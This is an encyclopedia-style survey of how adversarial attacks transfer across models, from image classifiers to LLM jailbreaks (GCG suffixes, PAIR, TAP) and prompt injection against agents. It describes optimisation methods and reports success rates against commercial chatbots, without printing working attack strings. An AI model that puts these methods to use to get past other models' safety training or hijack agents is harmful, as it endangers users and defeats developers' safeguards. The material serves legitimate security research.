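# Transfer of adversarial attacks across model sizes and families

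## What it means for an attack to transfer

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning model misbehave by giving it an input designed for that purpose. The attack transfers when the same input also works on a model that was not used to design it. Researchers described the effect in image classifiers in 2013. It has since become a concern for chatbots and AI agents, largely because of how companies release their models.

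Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run these open-weight models. Others keep the weights private and sell access to a closed model through a website or programming interface. An attacker can usually only send a closed model text and read its replies, but can examine the inner workings of a small open-weight model, use it to build an attack, and then send that attack to the closed model. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) treats this as a key security concern because the attacker doesn't need to practice on the target. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field's terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also concludes that open-weight models make transfer attacks on closed systems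 feasible.

The attacker prepares the input on the surrogate model, also called the source model or, in older papers, the substitute model. The target model is the one the attacker wants to affect.

### From misclassified images to jailbreaks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image $x$ that a classifier $f$ labelled correctly, they searched for the smallest change to the pixels, $r$, such that $f(x+r)=l$, where $l$ was a wrong label of their choosing. The changes they found were too slight for a person to notice, yet AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled a whole column of altered pictures "ostrich". A sizeable share of the altered images also fooled networks with a different number of layers, and even networks trained on a separate set of images, so the accidents of one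 training run can't fully explain the errors.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model give help it was trained to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. Like an altered image that fools a classifier, it is an adversarial input, because someone has searched for an input that makes a trained model produce output its developer tried to prevent. An image attack has to keep the alteration small, because an image changed enough to show a different object should get a different label. Changes to text are always visible, but Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that this hardly matters for jailbreaks. No rewording of a harmful request should get the model to answer it, so any added text counts as a fair attack.

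Success is harder to judge for a jailbreak than for an image attack, where one only has to compare two labels. Someone has to read the reply and decide whether it gives the forbidden help, since a reply can open with agreement and then say nothing useful. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) had three experts label 100 pairs of prompts and replies. The experts' labels agreed 95% of the time, and the best of six automatic judges matched the majority verdict on 88% of the pairs. *Position* (2025), a critical paper on the state of the field, argues more broadly that adversarial problems for language models are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate than the older problems.

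With attacks on AI agents, it is again fairly clear whether an attack succeeded. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for instance to read a mailbox and send email. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an incoming message, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's request. The attacker is usually a third party, whereas the person who jailbreaks a chatbot is usually its user. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested such attacks in AgentDojo, a simulated office with email, banking, travel booking and chat. After each run, a program inspects the simulated accounts to check whether the attack worked, for example whether money was transferred.

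Transfer is easy to confuse with universality. An attack is universal when a single component, such as a fixed string of text, works across many requests or tasks, whereas transfer is about whether an attack works across models. Neither property guarantees the other. For example, a string that gets one chatbot to comply with every harmful request but fails completely on another is universal but does not transfer.

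### What the attacker can see, and what models share

Security researchers classify attacks by the attacker's access. Vassilev and colleagues define the terms strictly. Their white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, and their black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send queries. They call the cases in between "gray-box". Work on language models usually uses the terms more loosely. For Hofer and colleagues, white-box access means having the weights, architecture and gradients, which every open-weight model provides. Many open-weight models would count as gray-box under the strict definition, since their developers often do not publish the training data. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. The looser usage is more convenient here because the weights are what an attacker can download.

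The best-known attack on language models depends on gradients. A model turns its input into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. The gradient describes, for each input number, how a chosen result would change if that number changed slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the model's weights, while an attacker uses them to adjust the input and leaves the weights unchanged.

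The surrogate and target models may be closely related or unrelated. Models in the same family come from one developer and share an architecture, much of their training data and a tokenizer, which splits text into the short pieces, or tokens, that the model processes. The Qwen3 family, for example, includes versions with 4 billion, 32 billion and 235 billion parameters. Models from different developers can also be related through distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Zou and colleagues built their attacks mainly on Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot trained on ChatGPT's answers, and they suggested that this training might explain why ChatGPT was easy to attack. An attacker can also create such a relationship deliberately, as Angell and colleagues did by training surrogates on a target's answers to harmless questions.

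### Searching with gradients

Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that often reads like gibberish. To find the suffix, GCG starts from an arbitrary string and improves it one token at a time.

The search first needs a goal that a computer can measure. GCG does not aim at a complete harmful answer, because a request has many possible answers and a fixed one would suit only that request. It aims at the opening of the reply, a few words that agree to help and restate the request. The reasoning is that a model which has begun to comply will usually carry on. Aiming at the first word alone would be too loose, since the suffix could then succeed by changing the subject to something harmless. So the quantity to reduce, the loss, is

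$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{opening} \mid \text{request} + \text{suffix}),$$

which falls as the chosen opening becomes more probable.

GCG next chooses which token to change. In the published experiments the suffix had 20 tokens, and a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands, so there are hundreds of thousands of possible single swaps, too many to try at every step. GCG uses the gradient to estimate quickly how each swap would affect the loss, and shortlists the 256 most promising replacements at each position, or 5,120 in all. The estimate is rough because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. GCG therefore draws 512 swaps at random from the shortlist, runs each one through the model to measure the actual loss, and starts the next step from the best. Five hundred steps take about 256,000 trial runs.

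To get a universal suffix, GCG sums the loss over many harmful requests (25 in these experiments), adding a new request only once the suffix works on the earlier ones. To encourage transfer, it also sums the loss over several surrogate models. This is simplest when the models share a tokenizer, because their gradients then refer to the same list of possible tokens. In 2023, suffixes produced this way worked on several commercial chatbots.

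GCG cannot run directly on a closed model. It computes gradients by working backwards through every layer, which requires the model's weights. Even calculating the loss requires the probability that a reply will open with particular words, and a chat service normally returns only finished text. An attacker must therefore either run GCG on a surrogate and hope the suffix transfers, or use a method that learns from the target's replies.

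The gradient may matter less to GCG than the name suggests. Hofer and colleagues compared ordinary GCG with a version that proposes token swaps at random, using prompt injections against the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The random version succeeded in about 33% of attempts and the gradient version in about 25%. The comparison covered only one small model and two of the four simulated settings, so it does not show that gradients are useless in general. The random version also still uses the probability of the chosen opening to rank its candidates, so the attacker still needs more than the model's text output.

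### Searching with an attacker model

Another kind of search uses a language model to write the attack prompts. In one version, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) by Chao and colleagues, an attacker model writes a candidate prompt, the target model replies, and a judge decides whether the reply counts as a jailbreak. If it does not, the attacker model receives the prompt, reply and verdict and writes a new attempt. The procedure uses only text that any customer of a closed service could see. PAIR made at most 90 queries per request and needed about 10 per success against Vicuna, compared with GCG's quarter of a million trial runs.

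GCG produces noise with the occasional recognisable phrase, while an attacker model produces readable persuasion, such as a role to play or an appeal to authority. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a later relative of PAIR, explores several lines of persuasion at once and drops the weak ones. When Hofer and colleagues tested TAP and GCG on the same small Qwen3 model, TAP hijacked the agent in about 45% of attempts and GCG in about 24%, although TAP did not use the model's weights. TAP depends on the attacker model complying, however, and safety-trained attacker models sometimes refused to write attacks, while some wrote injections that warned the target not to trust what followed.

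Transfer is less of a concern when attackers can search by querying the target, since they may not need a surrogate. Transfer still has a clear advantage because all the failed attempts happen on the attacker's own computer, and the target's operator sees only the finished input. Attackers can also combine the two methods by sending a prompt that PAIR finds on one model to any other model.

### Two rates

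The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful. This number can mislead by itself because some models answer harmful requests without any attack. Koala-7B, an early open-weight chatbot, gave harmful answers to 32% of the unmodified requests in one standard test. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, therefore report the difference between the success rates with and without the adversarial suffix.

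Transfer needs a rate that involves two models. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, define a prompt as transferable when the judge finds harmful behaviour both in the model it was made for and in the new one. The simplest transfer rate follows directly:

$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{\text{inputs that succeed on both surrogate and target}}{\text{inputs that succeed on the surrogate}}$$

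Chao and colleagues report that 27% of the PAIR prompts that jailbroke Vicuna, the surrogate model, also jailbroke GPT-4. Other papers divide by every input the attacker tried, including those that failed on the surrogate, so any transfer rate has to come with its denominator.

### Three views of transfer

Szegedy and colleagues, studying image networks, and Zou and colleagues, studying language models, hold that separately trained models share many of the same flaws, so an input that defeats one will often defeat others. Meade and colleagues and Hofer and colleagues hold that transfer is unreliable, and that suffixes that work on one model mostly fail on well-defended targets or on models from other families. Angell and colleagues hold that transfer depends on similarity, so an attack that is strong on the surrogate carries over to targets that represent text internally in much the same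 way.

These positions overlap, and some of the difference between them may come from the choice of models and judges. But if flaws are widely shared, a larger target or one from another company should offer little protection, whereas if transfer depends on similarity, the protection should depend on how much the two models have in common. The evidence on closely related models is mixed. Meade and colleagues found no reliable transfer between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, while Hofer and colleagues found substantial transfer within the Qwen3 family. The form of the attack may also matter. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), attacks on the numerical vectors inside a language model failed to transfer to other models, unlike the text jailbreaks in earlier work. It is also unclear whether a more robust surrogate yields stronger attacks, how much open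 weights help an attacker who can already query the target, and whether developers can block transferred attacks by varying their training or combining different models.

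## Substitute-model attacks and the case that models share flaws

The oldest evidence that models share flaws comes from image classifiers. Much of it uses MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. The classifier has to name the digit.

### Two explanations of the first results

Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training pictures into two halves and trained three small networks, two on the first half and one on the second. They altered test pictures just enough to fool one network every time, then showed them to the other two. Pictures made for the first network fooled a network of a different shape, trained on the same half, 26.2% of the time. They fooled a network of the same shape, trained on the other half, only 5.9% of the time, compared with about 2.5% for random noise of equal strength.

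Those rates are low partly because each alteration was the smallest that would fool the first network. When the researchers strengthened the same alterations from an average of 0.06 to 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the two rates rose to 98% and 43%. Noise that strong still caused errors less than 3% of the time.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images sit in "pockets" that ordinary images almost never fall into, but that are so densely scattered that every image has one nearby. This would explain how an accurate classifier can be so easy to fool. It doesn't explain why two networks should have pockets in the same places, and they acknowledged that their stability analysis left this open.

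Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed a simpler cause in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the total by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of pixels. With 784 pixels and an average weight size of 0.05, shifting each pixel by only 0.1 changes the total by almost 4.

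Deep networks are not linear, but developers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected the same trick to work on them. Their fast gradient sign method takes one step,

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L),$$

which moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss $L$, a measure of the network's error. On this account adversarial images fill broad regions, and the direction of the change matters more than the exact point it reaches. Networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so a direction that fools one should fool another.

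To test this, they attacked a deep network and gave the altered digits to two shallow models, a linear model and a strongly nonlinear radial basis function (RBF) network. When a shallow model and the deep network both got a digit wrong, the linear model chose the deep network's wrong answer 84.6% of the time and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Random guessing among the nine wrong digits would match about 11% of the time. The results fit the linear account, though the researchers said that account could not explain every shared mistake.

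### Training a substitute on the target's answers

The researchers in these experiments had trained every network themselves. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used transfer to attack models they could only query. Their attacker starts with a few realistic inputs, such as ten examples of each digit, queries the target model for their labels, and trains a poor first substitute on those labels.

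The attacker then enlarges the set. For each picture, the attacker works out the direction in which the substitute's score for the picture's label changes fastest, and adds a copy shifted a short way in that direction:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \cup \{\, x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x F_{y}(x)) : x \in S_k \,\}$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of pictures after $k$ rounds, $y$ is the label the target gave to $x$, $F_y$ is the substitute's score for that label, and $\lambda$ is the size of the shift. The shifted copies help locate the target's decision boundary, the border between inputs that get different labels. In each round the set doubles, the target labels the new copies, and the attacker retrains the substitute. Substitutes learned nothing useful from queries made of random noise. After several rounds the attacker runs the fast gradient sign method on the substitute and sends the results to the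 target.

The first commercial test was on MetaMind, a service that trained classifiers automatically. The researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and doubled the set six times to get 6,400 labelled pictures. MetaMind's model then misread 78.72% of the altered digits. When the researchers started from 150 MNIST pictures instead, it misread 84.24%. The substitutes were mediocre classifiers, so a substitute can be useful to an attacker without being accurate. The one grown from hand-drawn digits read only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for MetaMind's model.

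The researchers repeated the attack on services from Amazon and Google, with either a neural network or logistic regression (a simple linear method) as the substitute. The table shows the share of altered digits that each service misread.

| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
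| 2,000 (refined method) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The refined method saves queries by copying only a random sample of the pictures in later rounds. It also occasionally reverses the direction of the shift.

These rates are impressive for so few queries, but the targets were easy. The researchers attacked digit classifiers that each service had trained for them on MNIST data they uploaded, not a company's working product. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the full brightness range. The researchers calculated the rates over all 10,000 altered test digits, although both services already misread about 8% of the unaltered ones. Amazon's documentation also revealed that its model was a logistic regression, the same type as the substitute that did best against it after 800 queries.

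The choice of substitute somewhat affected how often attacks transferred, with rates ranging from 43% to 76% in a local test. The best substitute had the same architecture as the target, and the three worst lacked convolutional layers, the small sliding filters that most image networks use.

Adversarial attacks also transfer between models other than neural networks. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested altered digits across five kinds of classifier. A decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests, misclassified 87.42% of the digits made to fool a logistic regression. Neural networks had the lowest error rates, between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on which kind of model the digits were made to fool. Shared flaws were therefore common among these models, but their extent varied widely.

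### Several surrogates at once

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied transfer on ImageNet, a larger problem than MNIST, with photographs in 1,000 categories. They used five well-known networks: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They attacked 100 photographs that all five had labelled correctly.

Their untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, transferred well. Images made on one network fooled each of the others 61% to 95% of the time. Random noise of similar strength caused errors 14% to 33% of the time, so distortion alone explains some of this effect but not most of it. As with the digits, transfer depended on strength. Much fainter alterations still fooled the network they were made on, but fooled the others at most 16% of the time.

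Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, almost never transferred. The second network gave the chosen label in at most 4% of cases, and stronger alterations hardly helped. To find out why, Liu and colleagues altered one photograph along two directions and plotted the label each network gave to each version. The region of correct labels ended in roughly the same place for each network, but the wrong labels beyond it differed. This is enough for an untargeted attack to transfer, since it only has to leave the correct region, but a targeted attack has to reach the region of its chosen label. The plots also contained at most 21 of the 1,000 labels, so most labels could not be reached by changing the photograph in those two directions.

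They improved both kinds of attack by optimising a single image against several surrogates. For a targeted attack on $k$ surrogates, the image $x'$ minimises

$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, p_i(y' \mid x') + \lambda\, d(x, x'),$$

where $p_i(y' \mid x')$ is the probability that surrogate $i$ gives to the chosen label $y'$, the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, and $d$ measures the change to the image. In practice the researchers set $\lambda$ to zero for their optimisation attacks and controlled the size of the change in other ways. They used four networks as surrogates and kept the fifth as the target. Untargeted attacks then fooled the fifth network at least 94% of the time, with weaker alterations than before. Targeted attacks got the chosen label in 38% to 46% of cases when the fifth network was a ResNet, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. The ResNets may have done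 worst because two close relatives were always among the surrogates.

Liu and colleagues also tested images on Clarifai, a commercial service, without first querying it to build a surrogate. They did not know its model or training data, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. Of the targeted images made on VGG-16 alone, 57% received labels unrelated to the photograph and 2% received labels close to the target label. With four surrogates, the figures were 76% and 18%. The researchers judged the labels by eye, so these percentages are rough, but Clarifai is a better test of attacks on a real service than the digit classifiers on Amazon and Google.

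### Gradient alignment

A short calculation shows how an attack on one model can damage another. Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's loss at the original input, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. The attacker takes a step of length $e$ along the surrogate's gradient, $\delta = e\, g_s/\lVert g_s\rVert$. If the step is short enough for the target's loss to behave like a straight slope, the loss rises by

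$$L_t(x+\delta) - L_t(x) \approx g_t \cdot \delta = e\,\lVert g_t\rVert \cos\theta.$$

An attacker with white-box access would step along $g_t$ and gain $e\lVert g_t\rVert$, the most that a step of length $e$ can achieve. The transferred damage is therefore the white-box damage multiplied by $\cos\theta$.

Suppose the target's gradient has length 1.5, its cosine with the substitute's gradient is 0.4, and the target makes a mistake once its loss has risen by 1. A step of length 2 raises the loss by 3 in a white-box attack and by 1.2 in a transferred one, so both succeed. A step of length 1 raises it by 1.5 and 0.6, so only the white-box attack succeeds. This may be why the faint alterations in the earlier experiments fooled the network they were made for and few others.

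The same reasoning suggests why using several surrogates helps. Suppose four surrogates and a target have gradients of equal length, and the cosine similarity between any two of them is 0.4. The average of the four surrogate gradients then has a cosine similarity of about 0.54 with the target's gradient, because averaging keeps what the surrogate gradients share and partly cancels the parts specific to each.

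Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, built a more general theory on this linear approximation. They found that three quantities govern transfer. Two are in the formula above: the size of the target's gradient, which reflects how vulnerable the target is to any attack, and the alignment of the two gradients. The third is how much the surrogate's loss varies. A very flexible surrogate can have a bumpy loss, and an attack may settle into a dip or peak that exists only in that model, so it can fail even on the same type of model trained on different data. Simpler surrogates have smoother losses and usually give attacks that transfer better. Demontis and colleagues confirmed the pattern on digits, faces and Android malware, with models ranging from logistic regression to neural networks.

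The earlier digit experiments fit this. At 800 queries, Papernot and colleagues' logistic regression was a better substitute than their neural network against both services. In Szegedy and colleagues' tests, images made on a heavily simplified linear classifier fooled the other models between 34% and 76% of the time, compared with 2% to 29% for images made on a small neural network. But the linear classifier's images were also more than twice as distorted, so simplicity doesn't explain the whole difference.

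The linear approximation fails on larger models. Liu and colleagues measured average cosines of only 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of their ImageNet networks. These are above chance, since two random directions in a space of about 150,000 pixel values typically have a cosine near 0.003. Under the linear approximation, a transferred step should therefore do at most 4% of the white-box damage. But single steps along one network's gradient fooled the others between 75% and 93% of the time.

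Long steps explain part of the gap. The alterations that transferred were roughly 15 to 19 times as strong as the faint ones that fooled only their own network. That doesn't fully make up for a cosine of 0.02, which would call for a step 50 times as long as the white-box one. The rest presumably comes from curvature. The gradient at the starting point describes the slope only there, and the exact change in loss depends on the slope along the whole path:

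$$L_t(x+\delta) - L_t(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla L_t(x+u\delta)\cdot\delta \; du.$$

Two networks can have nearly perpendicular gradients at the original photograph and still both get worse further along the same line. This would be consistent with Liu and colleagues' plots, in which the networks' decision boundaries lay close together although their gradients pointed in different directions.

### How many directions two models share

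If models share flaws, many directions should fool both. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted these directions. They looked for directions at right angles to each other, so that none was a combination of the others, and kept those that raised the loss enough to cause a mistake. If every direction needs a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with the gradient, there can be at most $1/\alpha^2$ of them, rounded down and limited by the number of pixels. A threshold of 0.2, for example, allows 25 directions. A lower threshold lets directions stray further from the gradient, so there can be more of them for two models to share.

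For two simple digit networks of different depths, an average of about 44 directions fooled the source, and 25 of these also fooled the target. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. For two convolutional networks, about 15 directions fooled the source and only 2 of these fooled the target, although random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time.

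Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between models' decision boundaries. For one neural network, an adversarial change had to be 1.64 units long on average to reach the boundary, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 units from the first's. Their attacks used changes of length 5, so an image that crossed one boundary usually crossed the other too. Training the target on adversarial images widened the gap to 0.63, which was still too small to stop transfer. Related work by the same group led to ensemble adversarial training, in which a model also trains on attacks made against other models.

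Some attacks need no surrogate. One subtracted the average image of a 3 from the average image of a 7 and used the difference to push each digit towards the other class. This cut a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%, a deep network's from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. So at least some shared flaws come from the data rather than from anything the models have in common.

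The same paper gives a counterexample to the idea that all vulnerable models share flaws. A linear and a quadratic model both told 3s from 7s with over 98% accuracy, and attacks on one fooled the other more than 60% of the time. The researchers then added an artificial pattern to every picture by giving two central pixels the same sign in a 7 and opposite signs in a 3. The quadratic model could identify the digit by multiplying the two pixels, but the linear model could not use the pattern at all. After retraining, each model was still easy to fool, but attacks on one no longer worked on the other. An attacker had to combine the changes that fooled each model to fool both, because vulnerable models share attacks only if they rely on the same features.

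### Features that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues developed this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They treated a feature as any number $f(x)$ calculated from an image. With labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average, meaning $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can remove that correlation by making a small change to each image. A faint texture that is more common in photographs of cats than of dogs could be such a feature. It would help a classifier trained only for accuracy, but an attacker could add it to a picture of a dog without anyone noticing.

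To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a trained network assigned them to a different class, labelled each image with that class, and trained a new network on the result. Nearly all the training labels looked wrong to a person. Yet the new network did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the alterations must have contained patterns that help predict the label. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes how they also removed non-robust features from the training images. Networks trained on what remained were harder to fool but less accurate.

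Transfer then follows, because separate networks trained on similar photographs learn the same predictive patterns, and an attack that inserts one of these patterns misleads every network that uses it. This is the most persuasive case for shared flaws, because it accounts for transfer between different architectures and training sets. But *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the conclusion by comparing such features across different training methods, and the survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) still lists similar features, similar weights and similar decision boundaries as rival explanations.

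Ilyas and colleagues' account also allows architecture to affect transfer, since networks of different designs may learn different patterns from the same data. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that most attacks transferred only within the family of the network they were made on, except for attacks made on the VGG family, which transferred widely. Liu and colleagues had seen no such family effect in their untargeted attacks, where images made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 about as often as images made on the other ResNets did. The two papers do agree that attacks made on VGG-16 transfer outside its family. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) reports that Wu and colleagues also found more transfer between models with similar architectures. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*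 (2018) gives transfer rates for image models from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the source, the target and the dataset. That range is hard to reconcile with a strong claim that all models share the same flaws.

### From image classifiers to language models

Attacks on language models adopted much of the method. GCG uses several surrogates, and Angell and colleagues train surrogates on a target's answers. The idea that models learn the same patterns from similar data also applies to text in principle.

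Using gradients to compute an attack works less well on chatbots than on image models. A pixel can change by any amount, so someone attacking an image model can enlarge a change until it crosses the target's decision boundary as well as the surrogate's. Someone attacking a chatbot has to replace whole tokens. The gradient only roughly predicts the effect of a replacement, and the attacker can't make the same replacement slightly stronger.

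The image classifiers also shared a task. They sorted the same kinds of picture into the same ten or 1,000 categories, except for Clarifai, which had its own labels. Any wrong answer usually counted as a success. A jailbreak needs a particular result, so it is closer to a targeted attack, which on ImageNet almost never transferred from a single surrogate. The comparison is loose because a targeted image attack has to produce one exact label, while many different replies can contain the same forbidden help.

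Finally, nobody had trained these image classifiers to refuse anything. Chatbot developers add safety training after a model has learned from general text, and each company uses its own examples and methods. Two chatbots could therefore process language in similar ways but refuse in response to different cues. An attack that gets past one could then fail on the other, just as attacks stopped transferring between the linear and quadratic digit classifiers once the two relied on different features.

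## Suffixes that worked on commercial chatbots in 2023

The image experiments did not show whether a suffix built to defeat one chatbot's refusals would defeat another's. In July 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that such suffixes often did. They built suffixes on open-weight models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and used them to get harmful answers from chatbots run by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their result is still the best-known evidence that separately developed language models share flaws.

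### How the researchers built and tested the suffixes

Zou and colleagues first built AdvBench, a collection of 500 requests that a chatbot should refuse, on topics such as cybercrime, misinformation and dangerous advice. They wrote 50 examples and had an uncensored version of Vicuna generate more in the same style.

Before testing transfer, "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" (2023) tested whether one suffix could work across many requests on a single model. A suffix optimised on 25 requests against Vicuna-7B worked on 98% of 100 new requests to the same model. A suffix optimised the same way against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot worked on 84%.

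The researchers made three suffixes for the transfer tests, each optimised on 25 requests. Two came from separate runs against Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together. The third run added two versions of Guanaco, another open-weight chatbot, making four surrogates. GCG adds up the loss over all the surrogates, so the search favours strings that exploit something they have in common over strings that exploit a quirk of Vicuna-7B alone. The researchers also limited each gradient to unit length before adding it to the others, so that no single gradient could dominate the choice of token swaps. After 500 steps, they kept the suffix with the lowest loss.

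They then tried the suffixes on 388 new requests. They set OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to give the same reply every time. Google's PaLM-2 complied more often at its default setting, which is partly random, so they used that, collected eight replies to each input and counted a success if any of them complied.

A reply counted as compliant if it made a reasonable attempt at the task, even if it was incorrect. Deciding this sometimes took human judgement. Kolter (2023), a coauthor of the paper, demonstrated the attack live on GPT-3.5 in the talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. He got a tutorial on hotwiring a car, but admitted he had no idea whether the instructions would work.

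### Transfer to other open-weight models

Suffixes made for Vicuna-7B alone worked on larger Vicuna models nearly every time. This is the easiest kind of transfer, since the models belong to one family. The suffixes also succeeded on close to 100% of requests to several open-weight models that were not used in the search, though the rate was markedly lower for ChatGLM-6B, a Chinese model. Pythia-12B's near-perfect score is weak evidence of transfer, because the model complied almost as often when simply asked to begin its answer with agreement.

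Adversarial strings had transferred to larger models before 2023. Zou and colleagues cite work from 2019 in which strings made on a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 also worked on a 375-million-parameter version. In another experiment, about half of a set of three-token strings that made GPT-2 produce toxic text did the same to OpenAI's davinci-002. The new result in 2023 was that strings transferred reliably to a wide range of chatbots, including commercial ones trained to refuse.

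### One suffix, joined suffixes and any of several

The table shows the share of the 388 requests that succeeded on each commercial model. "Claude 1" is Claude Instant 1.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request, asking the model to start by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
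| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of the four inputs with suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

People usually quote the paper's attack success rates as 87.9% for GPT-3.5, 53.6% for GPT-4, 66% for PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude 2. The first two come from the paper's text and are higher than the 86.6% and 46.9% in its results table. For GPT-4, the difference is about 26 requests.

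All of these rates use the most generous rule, which counts a request as broken if any of the three suffixes or the joined version worked when tried in turn. A single suffix worked much less often. The best one against GPT-4 succeeded on 34.5% of requests, and GPT-4 answered 8% without any attack. That suffix was the better of two, so one picked at random would probably have done worse.

Joining the suffixes into one long string raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6%. It lowered the rate on GPT-4, where the model more often responded to the longer input by asking what the user meant. The rate on PaLM-2 also fell, by more than half.

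The any-of-several rule raises the rate most when different suffixes work on different requests. If the suffixes had succeeded independently of each other, the three GPT-4 rates in the table would combine to

$$1-(1-0.345)(1-0.291)(1-0.242)\approx 0.65,$$

even without the weaker Vicuna suffix. The measured rate was 46.9%, so the suffixes tended to succeed on the same requests. Some requests were easy to push past GPT-4's refusals, and others resisted everything the researchers had.

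PaLM-2's 66% is hard to compare with the other rates because PaLM-2 had up to 32 chances to comply with each request (eight replies to each of four inputs), while the other models had four. For the better Vicuna suffix, the probability that a single PaLM-2 reply complied could have been from about 5% to 31.7%, depending on how evenly the successes were spread over the requests.

The share of requests for which at least one of several suffixes works is still a fair measure of what a patient attacker could achieve, since trying four strings takes almost no effort. One of the researchers also spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked. An attack that transfers only part of the time can therefore be good enough for someone willing to make small changes by hand.

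Claude 2 was the clear exception, complying with only eight of 388 requests (2.1%), although Zou and colleagues stressed that it had never complied without a suffix. They also got harmful output from Claude 2 by playing a simple word game with it before sending the attack, but this took human ingenuity, and they didn't measure how often it worked.

### Why the authors thought the suffixes transferred

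Their first explanation for the transfer was that Vicuna had been distilled from ChatGPT. Researchers already knew that attacks on image models transfer better between a model and its distilled copy. This could explain why GPT-3.5 was the easiest target. If so, the lower success rates on GPT-4 and Claude 2 do not necessarily show progress in safety training, because Vicuna resembled those models less.

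The results only partly fit this explanation. The better Vicuna suffix did no better on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4, and only slightly better than on PaLM-2, though the attack had extra chances on PaLM-2. On Claude 1, that suffix worked on 2.6% of requests, while the suffix that also used Guanaco worked on 37.6%. The additional surrogates may have made the difference, but there was only one suffix of that kind, so luck in the search could also be the cause. The paper proposed a cleaner test, training similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and seeing whether attacks on the originals improved. Angell and colleagues later built surrogates in much this way.

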